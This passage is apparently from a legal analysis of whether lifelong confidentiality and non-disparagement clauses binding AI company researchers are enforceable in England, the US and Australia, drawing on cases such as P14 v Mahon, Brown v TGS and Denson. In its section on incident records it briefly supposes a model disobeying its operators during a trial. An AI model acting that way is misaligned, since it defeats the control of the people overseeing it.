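The clause barred Mahon from using or disclosing P14's confidential information during his employment and at any time afterwards. The contract defined this as P14's trade secrets and confidential information about its "business, products, affairs and finances". The clause was milder than those that have caused trouble at AI companies. Mahon could disclose anything in the public domain and anything the board authorised or the law required. He could also make protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that meet the conditions of the Employment Rights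 Act 1996.

Cavanagh still considered P14's clause too wide. Once an employee has left, a covenant may protect only trade secrets and other information of equivalent confidentiality. The clause also covered information that was merely confidential, with no time limit. He concluded that deleting some of the words would not save it.

The exemption for protected disclosures made no difference to this result. Such an exemption allows certain reports to certain people, but the employee must still keep everything else the clause covers to herself for the rest of her life. An AI company therefore cannot make an excessive clause reasonable by adding a sentence that permits reports to regulators, and a researcher whose concern falls outside the whistleblowing statute can still argue that the clause is too wide.

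### Which information an employer can protect

Cavanagh drew the line between trade secrets and merely confidential information from *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1980s. Faccenda sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. Its former sales manager set up a rival business with several of its staff, and Faccenda complained that they were using what they knew about its customers, routes and prices. They had not signed restrictive covenants, so the company had to rely on the duties that the law implies into every employment contract. The courts sorted what an employee learns at work into three classes:

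1. Trivial or public information, which no reasonable person would regard as confidential. An employee may disclose it at any time.
2. Merely confidential information, which an employee must keep to herself during the job, but which stays in her head and becomes part of her skill and knowledge. She may use it after she leaves.
3. Trade secrets, which she may not use or disclose even after she leaves, and even if she knows them by heart.

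The Court of Appeal decided that Faccenda's sales information was merely confidential, so the company lost. It also told judges what to consider in doubtful cases: whether the job regularly involved confidential material, what kind of information it was, whether the employer had made clear that it was secret, and whether the employee could easily separate it from information she was free to use.

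Cavanagh quoted a fuller definition of a trade secret, which Lord Justice Staughton gave in *Lansing Linde Ltd v Kerr* (1991). The information must be used in a business, and disclosing it to a competitor must be liable to cause the owner real or significant harm. The owner must also limit its circulation, or at least not encourage or permit widespread publication. The information need not be technical, and Staughton thought customers' names could qualify in an appropriate case.

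This definition is so broad that results are hard to predict. Faccenda could not protect its customer details and prices, but Cavanagh thought that P14's customer data and pricing strategy were probably trade secrets. P14 had taken care to keep them from other companies, especially Avanos, which could use them to manage without P14. Cavanagh acknowledged that the line is "notoriously difficult" to draw.

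He wrote that P14's clause covered trivial or public information as well as merely confidential information, although the clause expressly exempted anything in the public domain. Still, covering merely confidential information was enough to make the clause too wide.

### How much weight the ruling carries

*P14* was an interim ruling, which settles what the parties may do until trial. The hearing lasted a day, Mahon had not yet disclosed his documents, and Cavanagh stressed that he could not reach a final view. He wrote only that P14 was "unlikely" to show at trial that the clause was lawful. *P14 Medical Limited v Edward Mahon*, a summary by the law firm Machins, overstates the ruling by saying that the court held the clause too wide to enforce.

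At this stage a judge usually asks only whether there is a serious issue to try. Cavanagh also assessed who was likely to win, because about five of the six months would have passed before a trial judgment. His opinion is therefore more informative than many interim rulings. That reason did not apply to the confidentiality clause, however, which would never expire. A trial might not have changed his mind, since the width of a clause depends mainly on its wording and on what the parties expected when they signed.

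A bigger weakness is that the two sides largely agreed on the law, so Cavanagh did not have to consider whether a confidentiality clause might fall outside the restraint of trade doctrine. Six weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Peninsula*, the shopping centre case, which exempts from the doctrine types of promise that are an accepted part of commercial life. P14's clause looks like normal drafting. A judge who followed Cavanagh would have to refuse to enforce many clauses that employers regard as routine, and one unwilling to do that could now use *Peninsula* to justify enforcing them.

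Courts seldom get the chance to decide how much information a confidentiality clause may cover. *Restrictive covenants in practice* (England, 2025) describes *Kau Media* as a rare reported case in which a court examined a restrictive covenant at a full trial. Employers who do go to trial tend to care most about keeping the employee away from competitors. In *Tom James UK Limited v Max Potter* (2025), for example, a tailoring company sued a former salesman in the High Court. The main issues were whether he had broken his duties, including confidentiality, and whether his non-compete was enforceable. The scope of a confidentiality clause was not a main issue. The judge found no breach and refused to enforce the non-compete.

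*P14* is therefore useful to a former employee but not decisive. Her lawyer can cite a High Court judge who thought a fairly ordinary clause too wide, but the company's lawyer can reply that the opinion was provisional and that nobody had argued the point that might now decide her case.

### What the employee still owes

Mahon gained little from defeating the clause. Even without a valid clause, an employee has an implied duty not to use or disclose trade secrets after leaving, and Cavanagh granted P14 an injunction on that basis. P14 had asked for it to cover customer data, management accounts and profit margins, pricing strategy and customer contracts, and business strategy. Cavanagh said the classification was not clear-cut, but thought P14 would probably prove that this information amounted to trade secrets. He also enforced the three covenants until trial, so Mahon lost most of his value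 to Avanos for about three months.

Employees also owe a duty of confidence under equity, a body of judge-made law that does not depend on a contract. Cavanagh thought that after employment ends, this duty probably has the same scope as the duty implied in the employment contract, though a court may excuse some disclosures in the public interest.

An employee who defeats an express clause is therefore free to disclose confidential information that is not a trade secret. This freedom was of little use to Mahon, because Avanos valued him for his customer connections and pricing knowledge. It could be very useful to a safety researcher, who may want only to say that a company ignored a warning, without revealing a trade secret. But she gains this freedom only after she leaves. While she works for the company, she must keep such information to herself even if the clause is unenforceable.

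But the reference to business strategy should worry her. A company could describe many of its managers' decisions as strategy, including a decision to release a model early. Cavanagh singled out the customer data, pricing strategy and customer contracts as plainly harmful to disclose, but did not explain what P14's business strategy contained. His ruling is weak support for treating every management decision as a trade secret, though a company would still cite it.

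### The division among American courts

American employers use confidentiality clauses at least as freely. *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) studied agreements disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits. Their ProMarket summary, *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024), reports on 446 agreements between employers and workers from a single year of litigation. About 40 per cent did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry. Almost none had a time limit, and nearly half made the employee liable for legal fees. Companies that sue their former staff may draft more aggressively, so these proportions may not hold for all employers. But these are the companies against which employees are most likely to need the restraint defence.

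#### Courts that ask for little justification

Many American courts enforce confidentiality clauses more or less as written. They reason that a non-compete limits where someone can work, while a confidentiality clause limits only what she may disclose, so the employer has less to justify. Hrdy and Seaman give an extreme example from 1975, *Structural Dynamics*, in which a federal court in Michigan found that a company's former employees had taken no trade secrets, only skill and knowledge. The court still ruled that they had broken their confidentiality agreements, and awarded the company an injunction and a royalty for three years. It refused to enforce the non-compete in the same contract, so the confidentiality clause gave the company a remedy that the non-compete could not.

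Most courts don't go that far. They let an employer protect confidential information that is not a trade secret, but treat a clause as a non-compete if it would stop a former employee from using her general knowledge, skill and experience. This test is more generous to employers than *P14*, because it lets them restrict information indefinitely even if it is only confidential. Courts may also apply the limit loosely. In *Orthofix v Hunter* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a clause against a medical device salesman under Texas law, even though the clause had no exception for public information and the trial judge had found that the company was really complaining about his use of his skills.

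#### Wisconsin and Puerto Rico

Other courts do test confidentiality clauses as restraints. A Wisconsin statute voids a covenant not to compete unless it is reasonably necessary to protect the employer. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Wayne G. Tatge v. Chambers & Owen, Inc* (1998), the employer argued that the statute did not apply to a promise to keep its customer data, programs and business practices secret. The court disagreed, because the company was trying to keep the information from its competitors. The court thought that ignoring the statute because of the clause's label would be "an exercise in semantics."

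Tatge lost anyway. He had worked for the company since 1981, and it dismissed him because he refused to sign the agreement in 1993. The court held that the statute voids unreasonable covenants but does not protect an employee fired for refusing to sign one. It did not decide whether the clause was unreasonable. An AI researcher in Wisconsin may therefore be safer signing a dubious clause and challenging it later than refusing to sign.

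The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England and Puerto Rico, reached a firmer conclusion in *TLS Management v Rodríguez-Toledo* (2020). TLS, a tax-planning company, had sued a former worker, Rodríguez, whose agreement covered any information he might obtain while working there. Applying Puerto Rico law, the court said that a confidentiality clause is too broad if it covers general knowledge that belongs to the employee, information that is already public, or information that he properly received from other people. TLS's clause covered all three. TLS admitted that the clause covered even the company's operating agreement, whole sections of which were on the internet. The court refused to enforce the clause or to rewrite it.

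Hrdy and Seaman found similar rulings in Arizona, Illinois, Virginia and several other states. In 2021, a federal judge in New York refused to enforce the confidentiality terms that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had imposed on an employee. A federal court's view of Puerto Rico law doesn't bind any state's courts, but the First Circuit drew the three faults it identified from decisions across the country, so other judges could easily adopt them.

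#### California

In California the outcome depends on whether section 16600, the state's ban on restraints on a person's profession, applies to a confidentiality clause. The leading case is *Brown v TGS Management* (2020). Brown specialised in statistical arbitrage, a form of computerised trading that profits from patterns in prices. His contract treated as confidential any information "used or usable in" the business of trading securities. It exempted generally known information, but the appeal court considered this exemption useless to him, because statistical arbitrage makes money only when its methods are not generally known. The court held the clause void because it would have kept him out of his field for life, making it a non-compete in effect.

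A person who tests AI models for dangerous abilities could make a similar argument. Some of what evaluators know about drawing out a model's abilities is unpublished, and an evaluator who could use only published techniques would be much worse at her job.

Under the reasoning in *Brown*, a researcher could use a confidentiality clause's effect on her future work as a defence to a claim about what she told a newspaper. A company might object that courts strike down these clauses to protect competition, and that a researcher who talks to a journalist is not competing with anyone. But Brown's alleged breach did not involve a rival either. According to the employment law firm Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrator's Award*, he had attached information about TGS's profits and bonus calculations to a legal petition. TGS relied on the clause to refuse him further bonuses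 and to demand the return of some pay he had already received, according to Mondaq's *California Court Strikes Down Overbroad Confidentiality Agreement as a De Facto Non-Compete*. The court considered what the clause would prevent Brown from doing in his career and held it void, even though his alleged breach was of a different kind.

In January 2022 a San Francisco trial court applied *Brown* to Google in *Doe v. Google*. The agreement at issue covered all information about Google's business that was not generally known. The judge held that it was void because it implicitly prevented employees from describing their skills and experience to prospective employers. In the same ruling, the judge rejected arguments on ten other claims because the workers had not shown that Google's documents were unlawful on their face.

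Of these cases, this ruling comes closest to the AI companies, but it doesn't bind other courts. Hrdy, on the blog Written Description (2023), called it "quite extreme" even compared with the other decisions she and Seaman had reviewed. Google later settled the case for $27 million, according to Albergotti's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (2023). The settlement covered 96,939 employees, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* put individual payments at $20 to $79. Older California cases still help employers. One from 1987, which Littler quoted in a review of the state's law, held that agreements to protect an employer's proprietary information do not violate section 16600. *Brown* is easiest to reconcile with that case if it applies only to clauses that would seriously hinder a person's career.

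#### Which way American law is moving

Hrdy and Seaman see a growing number of decisions against broad confidentiality clauses. But *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*, a newer survey in the *Washington University Law Review* (2026), concludes that courts still generally approve these clauses without much scrutiny. Both can be true, since rulings against employers can become more common and still be a minority.

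They also recommend similar reforms. Hrdy and Seaman would presume that a clause reaching beyond trade secrets is unenforceable unless the employer proves that it protects legitimately secret information and does not work as a non-compete. Employers object that trade secrets are hard to prove in court, so they need contracts to fill the gap. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* replies that this amounts to admitting that they want to win cases they would otherwise deserve to lose. The reply is a little unfair, because some information is worth protecting even though it fails a technical part of the trade secret definition. But this would justify a clause covering only that information, not everything an employee learns.

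### What safety staff know

An English court that refused to enforce a broad clause would still have to decide whether a former researcher had disclosed a trade secret. An American court would also have to decide this if the company sued under trade secret law as well. The First Circuit summarised the usual American definition of a trade secret in four parts: the information must be distinct from general knowledge, it must not be readily obtainable by proper means, it must have independent value, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. British regulations have contained a similar definition since 2018.

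The company has to identify the secret precisely. TLS told the court it had about 53 tax-planning methods but did not describe them, and at the hearing it could not say which parts of its reports were secret. It lost on that ground. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it sued a researcher for revealing its "safety processes" without saying what was special about them.

#### Model weights and training methods

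The weights of an unreleased model are the easiest case. A competitor that obtained them could run the model without paying to train it, so AI companies restrict access to them. The details of a company's training methods, such as the exact mixture of data or the settings of a training run, are also likely to be trade secrets if competitors do not know them. A researcher is still free to use her general knowledge of training models, even if she learned all of it at one company. She is also free to use techniques that appear in published papers.

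Few safety warnings depend on any of this. A researcher can explain why a model worries her without publishing its weights.

#### Results of dangerous-capability tests

Companies test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Suppose the results for an unreleased model are alarming. The company has a good argument that the results are a trade secret, because competitors would learn from them how capable the model is before its launch and which safeguards had failed.

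American law supports this argument through the idea of negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' statutes, gives the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. Such research is valuable because a competitor who learns the result can avoid repeating the mistake. A company could say the same about a safety technique that it tried without success. Hrdy and Seaman cite one scholar, Amir Khoury, who argues that researchers should report such failures and that the law should stop protecting them.

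How much a researcher reveals would therefore matter a good deal. The test questions, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the detailed scores would help a competitor. A bare statement that the model gave dangerous help would usually be much less useful to it. Results can also lose their secrecy. Outsiders can run similar tests once a company has released a model, and results the company has published are no longer secret. Mondaq's *Do You Dare Enforce Post-Termination Restrictive Covenants* reported that in *Dare International Ltd v Stephen Soliman*, a dispute between a trading company and its former traders, the English court found that the relevant confidential information had a shelf life of 12 months. AI companies replace their models so often that a court might well find that many test results become outdated at least as quickly.

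#### Incident records

A record of an incident, such as a model disobeying its operators during a trial, usually combines technical details with facts that are mainly embarrassing. The technical details can be a trade secret, since they may reveal how the company's systems work or how to attack them. The embarrassing facts are harder to classify. Under the *Lansing Linde* definition, a trade secret must be liable to cause real harm if a competitor obtains it, and the company could argue that a competitor would use the incident to lure away its customers.

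A judge should be wary of this argument, because it would turn almost any discreditable fact into a trade secret. The definition makes more sense if the competitor must gain by using the information in its own work. An older American summary of the law also excluded information about "single or ephemeral events", such as the amount of a secret bid. That would have excluded most incidents, but modern American statutes have dropped the exclusion, so an American company could at least argue that information about one event can be a trade secret.

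#### Managers' decisions about risk

A company has an interest in keeping its future plans secret, including its release dates and how much computing power it intends to devote to a project. A plan becomes less valuable to competitors once it has been carried out. If managers cut short a round of testing to meet a launch date, a competitor gains little by learning about it after the launch. The company might answer that the decision shows how long its tests take and how it weighs speed against caution, which would interest anyone trying to beat it to the next release. This argument is reasonable a month after the decision but poor after two years.

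A former employee in England would probably be free to describe the old decision if the express clause were void, because the Court of Appeal in *Faccenda* limited the implied duty to information confidential enough to amount to a trade secret. A company might argue that the decision is still protected, since the courts in *Faccenda* described merely confidential information as something that becomes part of the employee's skill, and remembering one bad meeting does not improve an engineer's skill. But information is not more confidential because the employee has no use for it.

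#### Information that is dangerous to publish

The employer's case is strongest for information that could hurt people, such as instructions a model has produced for making a pathogen, or a method of defeating the model's safeguards. This information doesn't fit easily into trade secret law, which protects the owner's commercial interests, because instructions for a weapon might have no legitimate commercial value. If they were not a trade secret, the implied duty of confidentiality might not cover them, and the company would need an express clause to stop a former employee from publishing them.

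Public safety is not among the interests that usually justify a restraint in English law. A company could argue that its own interests are at stake, because a disaster caused by leaked information would expose it to lawsuits and could destroy its business. A judge would be unlikely to reject that argument, particularly as the public interest here favours secrecy. But the argument justifies only a clause limited to dangerous technical information, and *Kau Media* suggests that a company could not save a wider clause by promising to enforce it sparingly. A narrow clause would not prevent most warnings, because a researcher can say that a model provides instructions for making a weapon without repeating them.

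### The specimen clause

Clause 1 of the specimen contract, the lifelong ban on disclosing "any information" about the company, is wider than P14's clause in almost every respect. It covers information that is not confidential and has none of P14's exceptions. If an English court followed *P14*, the clause would fail. It would probably fail even if the court considered *P14* too strict, because no employer has a legitimate interest in stopping a former employee from repeating what is on its website. Arguing that confidentiality clauses are normal in commercial life would not help the company much, because it would have to show that clauses without any of the normal exceptions are also normal.

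The company could point out that clause 1 forbids only disclosure, whereas P14's clause also forbade Mahon to use what he knew. A researcher could therefore, in theory, use everything she had learned at another laboratory, as long as she never mentioned it. But people cannot do research without talking to their colleagues. The judge in *Doe v. Google* also thought it enough that employees could not describe their experience to a prospective employer.

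In the United States, the result would depend on the state. Clause 1 has at least two of the faults the First Circuit identified, because it covers public information and information from other sources. A court could easily read it to cover general knowledge too. In Wisconsin, it would be void unless the company could show that a lifelong ban on disclosing any information was reasonably necessary. A California court would probably treat it as a disguised non-compete if the researcher could show that it would seriously obstruct her career. In a state whose courts enforce such clauses as written, she might escape liability for repeating public information but still lose if she described the cancelled safety test.

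If an English court struck down clause 1, a former researcher could probably say that managers had cut testing short before a past launch. Describing the results of tests on an unreleased model would be riskier, and she still could not publish its weights. The company could have reached nearly the same position by limiting clause 1 to trade secrets and dangerous technical information. A court would be much more likely to enforce that narrower clause, and the researcher could speak about the shortened testing without first having to win an argument about restraint of trade.

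## Testing a non-disparagement clause

A former employee can criticise a company without taking its customers, using its secrets or joining a rival. A company that sues over a non-disparagement clause can therefore first argue that the clause does not restrain trade. If the court agrees, the company does not have to show that the clause is reasonable.

### Whether silence restrains a trade

An Australian judge considered that argument in *Network Ten v van Onselen* (2023). Peter van Onselen, an academic and journalist, was political editor of the television company Network Ten until March 2023. He left under a deed, a formal contract, in exchange for a $71,000 redundancy payment, according to The New Daily's *Van Onselen loses Network Ten contract breach lawsuit* (2023). In the deed, he and Ten each promised not to disparage the other or say anything that might harm the other's reputation.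 In May he wrote an article in *The Australian* about Ten's finances and the falling share price of its American owner, Paramount. Ten sued him in the Supreme Court of New South Wales.

Van Onselen argued that the clause covered only attacks made in bad faith and left him free to make fair comment. Chief Judge Hammerschlag found no exception for fair comment in the wording. Fair comment is a defence to defamation, but Ten was suing for breach of contract. *When (lack of) silence is golden* (Temby, Bare and Power, 2023) explains that van Onselen also relied on a conversation with a Ten executive before he signed, but the judge preferred the executive's account of it.

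Van Onselen then argued that the clause was an invalid restraint of trade. The law firm Swaab calls this argument novel, and neither side's barrister could cite a case in which a court had treated a non-disparagement clause that way. Hammerschlag saw "no conceptual reason" why such a clause could not restrain trade, but he looked at how this one worked in practice. It stopped van Onselen from disparaging Ten and the companies and people connected with it, but he could write what he liked about everyone else. Hammerschlag held that this did not restrain him in his profession in any meaningful way, and that any link between the clause and a loss of income was too remote.

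The decision does not bind English courts, but it is discouraging for AI staff. Commenting on organisations is a large part of a journalist's work. If barring a journalist from discussing one subject has no real effect on his trade, a similar bar would surely have none on an engineer's.

#### Researchers who publish assessments

A researcher who assesses AI models for a living has a better case than van Onselen, who could write about many subjects besides Ten. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator who may not criticise one of them cannot publish an honest comparison of the leading models unless that company's model does well. An organisation that exists to make such comparisons would have good reason not to hire her.

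The company would reply that she can assess other companies' models and leave its own to her colleagues, as people with conflicts of interest often do. It could also argue that the clause lets her report results neutrally, since a table of test scores contains no slighting language. According to Fraser and Kovacs (2023), in *"You can't say that!" Testing the boundaries of non-disparagement clauses*, Hammerschlag looked for such language or an intention to discredit Ten. He pointed to van Onselen's statements that Ten's sales and ratings had "plummeted" and that it might end up "limping along".

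But an evaluator also has to explain what the scores mean. Hammerschlag rejected van Onselen's claim that he had only repeated public information, because his article combined analysis, inferences and conclusions in "a pejorative whole". A report concluding that a model is too dangerous to release would fit that description quite well.

The researcher would need evidence about the work she does or could do, such as how much of it concerns her former employer and whether an evaluation group had turned her down because of the clause. A colleague who develops training methods would struggle to prove any of this. The argument could therefore free a minority of safety staff while the rest remain bound by the same clause.

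#### An English case about a magazine

The barristers in *van Onselen* apparently did not cite *Neville v Dominion of Canada News* (1915), an English decision that would have helped him. A weekly magazine claimed to give honest advice to people thinking of buying land in Canada. Neville, a director of a company that sold such land, had lent the magazine's owners £1,490. He agreed to accept a smaller sum unless they published any comment on his company, its directors, its business or its land, in which case they would owe the full debt. They published comments about him, and he sued for the full amount.

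He lost on two grounds, according to the summary in the Court of Appeal's *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017). The promise was a restraint of trade wider than he reasonably needed to protect himself. It was also contrary to public policy, because it was inconsistent with the proper conduct of a newspaper in the public interest.

*Neville* is good authority that a promise of silence can restrain the trade of someone who publishes assessments for a living. An English High Court judge would have to take it more seriously than *van Onselen*. An independent evaluator resembles the magazine because her readers rely on her for honest advice about other people's products. If her old contract also forbids her to mention that it exists, as clause 3 of the specimen does, her readers cannot find out that she has promised not to criticise one of the companies she covers.

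Unlike a non-disparagement clause, however, Neville's clause banned all comment, favourable or not. The magazine also already had readers to mislead, whereas a researcher usually signs before she has any. The Court of Appeal in *Mionis* read the earlier case narrowly. It noted that Neville had more or less controlled the magazine until shortly before the agreement, and it thought the 1915 judges were concerned about something close to a bribe to protect his shady business practices.

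### Reputation as a legitimate interest

If the doctrine applies, the company has to identify a legitimate interest. The list of such interests that Hyam quoted in *Kau Media* includes customer connections, trade secrets and a stable workforce, but not reputation. Hammerschlag was willing to protect reputation as part of goodwill, the value a business gets from its good name and its customers' loyalty. He held that even if Ten's clause restrained trade, it went no further than necessary to protect its goodwill against a senior and well-known former employee. He had already decided the case on the other ground, so this finding carries less weight.

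A former employee can argue that no company has a legitimate interest in suppressing true criticism. In *Herbert Morris*, Lord Parker distinguished between protecting something an employer already has and gaining an advantage over potential competitors. A company whose former staff may never mention its failings has a better reputation than it has earned, which looks like an advantage. Defamation law similarly gives no remedy for true statements.

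The company could answer that people make contracts to obtain more than the general law gives them, and that an insider's criticism does unusual damage because people assume she is well informed. Temby and colleagues note that the court in *van Onselen* accepted a version of this second point: a prominent person can amplify a criticism merely by repeating it. This is a fair reason to let a company seek some protection from its former executives, but a much weaker reason to bind a junior engineer who is unknown outside the company.

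The clause's width is a harder problem for the company, although *van Onselen* offers it some support. Ten's clause had no time limit and covered true statements, except those about another former employee's lawsuit, and Hammerschlag still thought it went no further than necessary. But the promise was mutual, and van Onselen had negotiated it largely through a solicitor. Hammerschlag also found no detriment to the public. That finding is easier to accept for statements about a television company's prospects than for statements about an AI company's release of an inadequately tested model.

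An AI company could protect most of its legitimate goodwill with a milder clause, such as one that bars all staff from making false statements about it and bars senior staff from attacking it publicly for a year or so after they leave. The confidentiality clause would protect its secrets. The company would have to justify also requiring every employee to keep quiet for life about facts that are true and already public, and it is hard to see how it could.

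### Clauses too vague to enforce

An employee can sometimes defeat a clause without showing that it restrains her trade, because a contract must be clear enough for both sides to know what they have agreed. Jessica Denson won on this ground in *Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President, Inc.* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The judge's reasons for rejecting each of the two clauses need to be considered separately, because readers may be tempted to cite the case for more than it decided.

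Denson joined Donald Trump's presidential campaign in August 2016 to run its phone banks. Before she started, the campaign had her sign a standard contract with two promises that applied during her service "and at all times thereafter". She promised not to disclose confidential information, which the contract defined as 35 categories of information, including "personal life", "relationships" and "meetings", as well as anything Trump insisted should remain private. She also promised not to "demean or disparage publicly" the campaign, Trump, his family, any company he or his family owned or controlled, or any of their products or assets.

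In 2017 she sued the campaign for sex discrimination, harassment and slander. The campaign responded by claiming in arbitration that her lawsuit and related statements had broken both promises. It won an award, which an appeal court later set aside. She then asked for a ruling that the promises were invalid.

#### The non-disclosure clause

Judge Gardephe tested the non-disclosure clause under New York's rule for restrictive covenants, as applied in *BDO Seidman*. Under that rule, a court considers how long a covenant lasts, where it applies, whether the employer needs it, and how it harms the employee and the public. The clause failed every part of the test. It lasted forever, and its categories were so broad and vague that they could cover anything about the campaign. Gardephe accepted that the campaign might have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret, such as its polling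 and its plans for reaching voters, but the clause went far beyond that. Employees could not tell what they were allowed to say, so the clause discouraged them from speaking about matters of public interest, which harmed both them and the public.

This reasoning would help a former AI employee in New York. Clause 1 of the specimen, which bans disclosing any information about the company, has the same faults. Gardephe also treated the loss of speech as part of the ordinary test for a restraint, and the safety of AI models is a matter of public interest.

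Gardephe's second reason for rejecting the non-disclosure clause was that the two sides had never really agreed on its terms, since Denson could not have known what speech she was giving up.

#### The non-disparagement clause

Denson argued that New York's test applied to the non-disparagement clause too, but the cases she cited all concerned other kinds of covenant. Gardephe held that she had not shown that the test applied to non-disparagement clauses, and did not apply it. He left open whether a better-supported argument could succeed. *Denson* is therefore not an example of a court striking down a ban on criticism as a restraint of trade.

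He rejected the clause only because it was indefinite, given the number of people and businesses that Denson had promised not to disparage. Trump alone was affiliated with more than 500 companies, and the clause extended to the companies and assets of relatives whom the contract did not name. The word "disparage" was not a problem, as other courts have found it clear enough. The campaign did not argue that the clause was definite enough.

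Most AI companies could easily avoid this fault by protecting only "the Company", as clause 2 of the specimen does, so that an employee knows exactly whom she may not criticise. A clause that also protected every affiliate, investor, officer and product of a group the size of Google's would be easier to challenge.

#### What Denson won

The court declared both clauses invalid and unenforceable as to Denson. She had also sued on behalf of other staff, but this ruling did not release them. The court did not grant her an injunction because her complaint had not asked for one.

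The campaign had tried to have the case dismissed by telling the court that it did not intend to enforce the agreement against her for expressing her opinions. Gardephe gave this little weight because the campaign had not definitively given up its rights and had already pursued or threatened several former employees. Google's assurance to its British staff similarly does not amend their contracts. But Google does not have the campaign's record of enforcement, so an American court might be less willing to find that a former DeepMind employee had a real dispute to resolve.

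### Freedom of expression

English law gives a former employee another defence besides restraint of trade. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information. The law may restrict that freedom to protect other people's reputation or rights, among other purposes, but only as far as is necessary in a democratic society, so a judge has to ask whether the restriction is proportionate. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court must have particular regard to freedom of expression before granting any civil remedy that might affect it.

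A company might argue that an employee gave up this freedom by signing. The businessman Sabby Mionis made the same argument against a Greek newspaper, *Demokratia*. He had sued it for libel in London after it published 18 articles connecting him with a list of Greek citizens with accounts at a Swiss bank. In a 2013 settlement, Mionis dropped his claim and the newspaper promised not to refer to him or his close family in any article anywhere, except in fair reports of court cases and parliamentary inquiries. Within eight months it had published two articles that referred to him without naming him.

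The trial judge refused to enforce the promise because he thought it too vague for a newspaper that had to keep covering the story. On appeal, the newspaper dropped that point and argued that the clause was disproportionate.

Lady Justice Sharp, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, held that section 12 applies even when the restriction comes from a private contract. The parties cannot opt out of it, and a court can consider the public's interest in receiving information as well as the parties' own rights. But courts still give the contract great weight, and would need "a strong case" to refuse to enforce one that settled litigation with expert lawyers on both sides. Sharp found no strong case for refusing and granted the injunction.

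The newspaper's promise was wider than any non-disparagement clause because it forbade even praise. An AI company can therefore cite *Mionis* to show that a very broad promise of silence is not automatically disproportionate. The former employee's lawyer would point out that the decision depended heavily on the circumstances of the settlement. Sharp stressed that the two sides had similar bargaining power, had negotiated at length, and had each gained something from ending the case. Few people who join an AI company sign their employment contracts in those circumstances. Sharp also cited *Rommelfanger v Germany* (1989), in which the European Commission of Human Rights decided that employees do not waive their freedom of expression simply by being employed, although the parties could in principle agree to a waiver.

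#### Criticism and confidential information

Sharp reviewed two earlier cases that bear on what a safety researcher might say. In *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* (2001), London's public transport authority tried to stop publication of a report criticising plans for a public-private partnership to run the Underground. The report drew on bidders' commercial information, which was covered by confidentiality agreements, but the published version would omit the sensitive parts. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because it wanted to protect genuine commercial secrets while letting the public hear serious criticism from a responsible source. Lord Justice Sedley saw nothing to justify suppressing debate through "a bare contractual obligation of silence".

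In *Associated Newspapers v Prince of Wales* (2006), one of Prince Charles's employees leaked his private journals to a newspaper. The court gave considerable weight to her duty of confidence, and thought an express contract might add to that weight. Publication had to be sufficiently in the public interest to justify breaking a confidence, so it was not enough that the public would find the journals interesting.

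This second case helps an AI company much more with a confidentiality clause than with a non-disparagement clause. A researcher who criticises a published safety report discloses no secret, so when the interests are balanced, her former employer can rely only on its reputation and the contract. If she wants to describe unpublished test results, she has to meet the more demanding legal test, and she would be wise to leave out technical details, as the editors of the London report did.

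#### How this differs from restraint of trade

If a court finds that the clause is an unreasonable restraint, it will not enforce it, whatever the employee said. But under section 12, the clause may remain valid, and the court decides whether to grant a particular remedy for a particular statement, so an employee who defeats an injunction against one article could still face a claim over the next.

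Section 12 also helps her. The validity of a restraint depends on the circumstances when she signed, but a judge considering proportionality can look at the public interest today. If she is speaking through a newspaper, section 12 directs the court to consider whether publication would be in the public interest. A company that wants to stop publication before trial must also show that it is likely to win, not merely that there is a serious issue to try.

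The First Amendment gives American employees of private companies much less protection, because it restricts the government and not private employers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President, Inc* (2020) summarises a brief in which press groups argued that the Trump campaign's agreement violated the public's right to receive information. In a related case, a New York appeal court had already held that the campaign's non-disparagement clause did not improperly intrude on Denson's freedom of expression, since it was an agreement between private parties. The summary also mentions a 2019 ruling that Baltimore had acted unconstitutionally by making victims of alleged police misconduct sign non-disclosure agreements in order to settle. Baltimore is a public authority, so a researcher leaving OpenAI could not rely on that ruling against her employer.

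### When the employee signed

The same non-disparagement clause may be enforceable in a settlement but not in an employment contract, because a company has a better reason to ask for silence when it settles a dispute than when it hires someone.

#### In settling a dispute

Courts are most willing to enforce promises that end a dispute. A person who settles gives up the chance of winning in court to avoid the risk of losing, and the other side would have little reason to pay if the accusations could resume the next day. In the High Court of Justice's *Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Ltd v Compagnie Noga* (2007), a company had accused a bank of dishonesty over the sale of some Nigerian debts. It settled with the bank and promised not to repeat the accusation, but then wanted to repeat it at the trial of its claims against others. The judge held the settlement valid, contrasting a private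 claim for damages with a bargain over a public offence.

Breaking a non-disparagement promise can lead to a fine or prison if the promise was made to a court. Ashfords' *If you haven't got anything nice to say* (2024) describes a company director who had settled a dispute with his family's business and promised not to make derogatory comments about it. He made some, and the company sued him for harassment. He settled that claim by promising the court that he would stop, then sent more emails and posted a video on YouTube. The High Court held him in contempt. It made no difference whether his comments were true, and he had given up his Article 10 arguments by settling. Someone who had promised only the company would have been in a better position, because contempt punishes disobedience to the court.

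In *Creak v Ford* (2023), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the restraint of trade doctrine applies to settlement agreements (Phillips, 2023, *Restraint of trade in settlement deeds*), so a clause in a settlement can still be challenged. A car dealer had settled a claim by Ford by agreeing to stop selling vehicles under its brand, and the court found the restraints reasonable. If the original dispute was about a restraint, the certainty of having resolved it is itself a legitimate interest. An AI researcher who settles an unfair dismissal claim is not settling a dispute about a restraint, so she could argue that her employer has no such interest.

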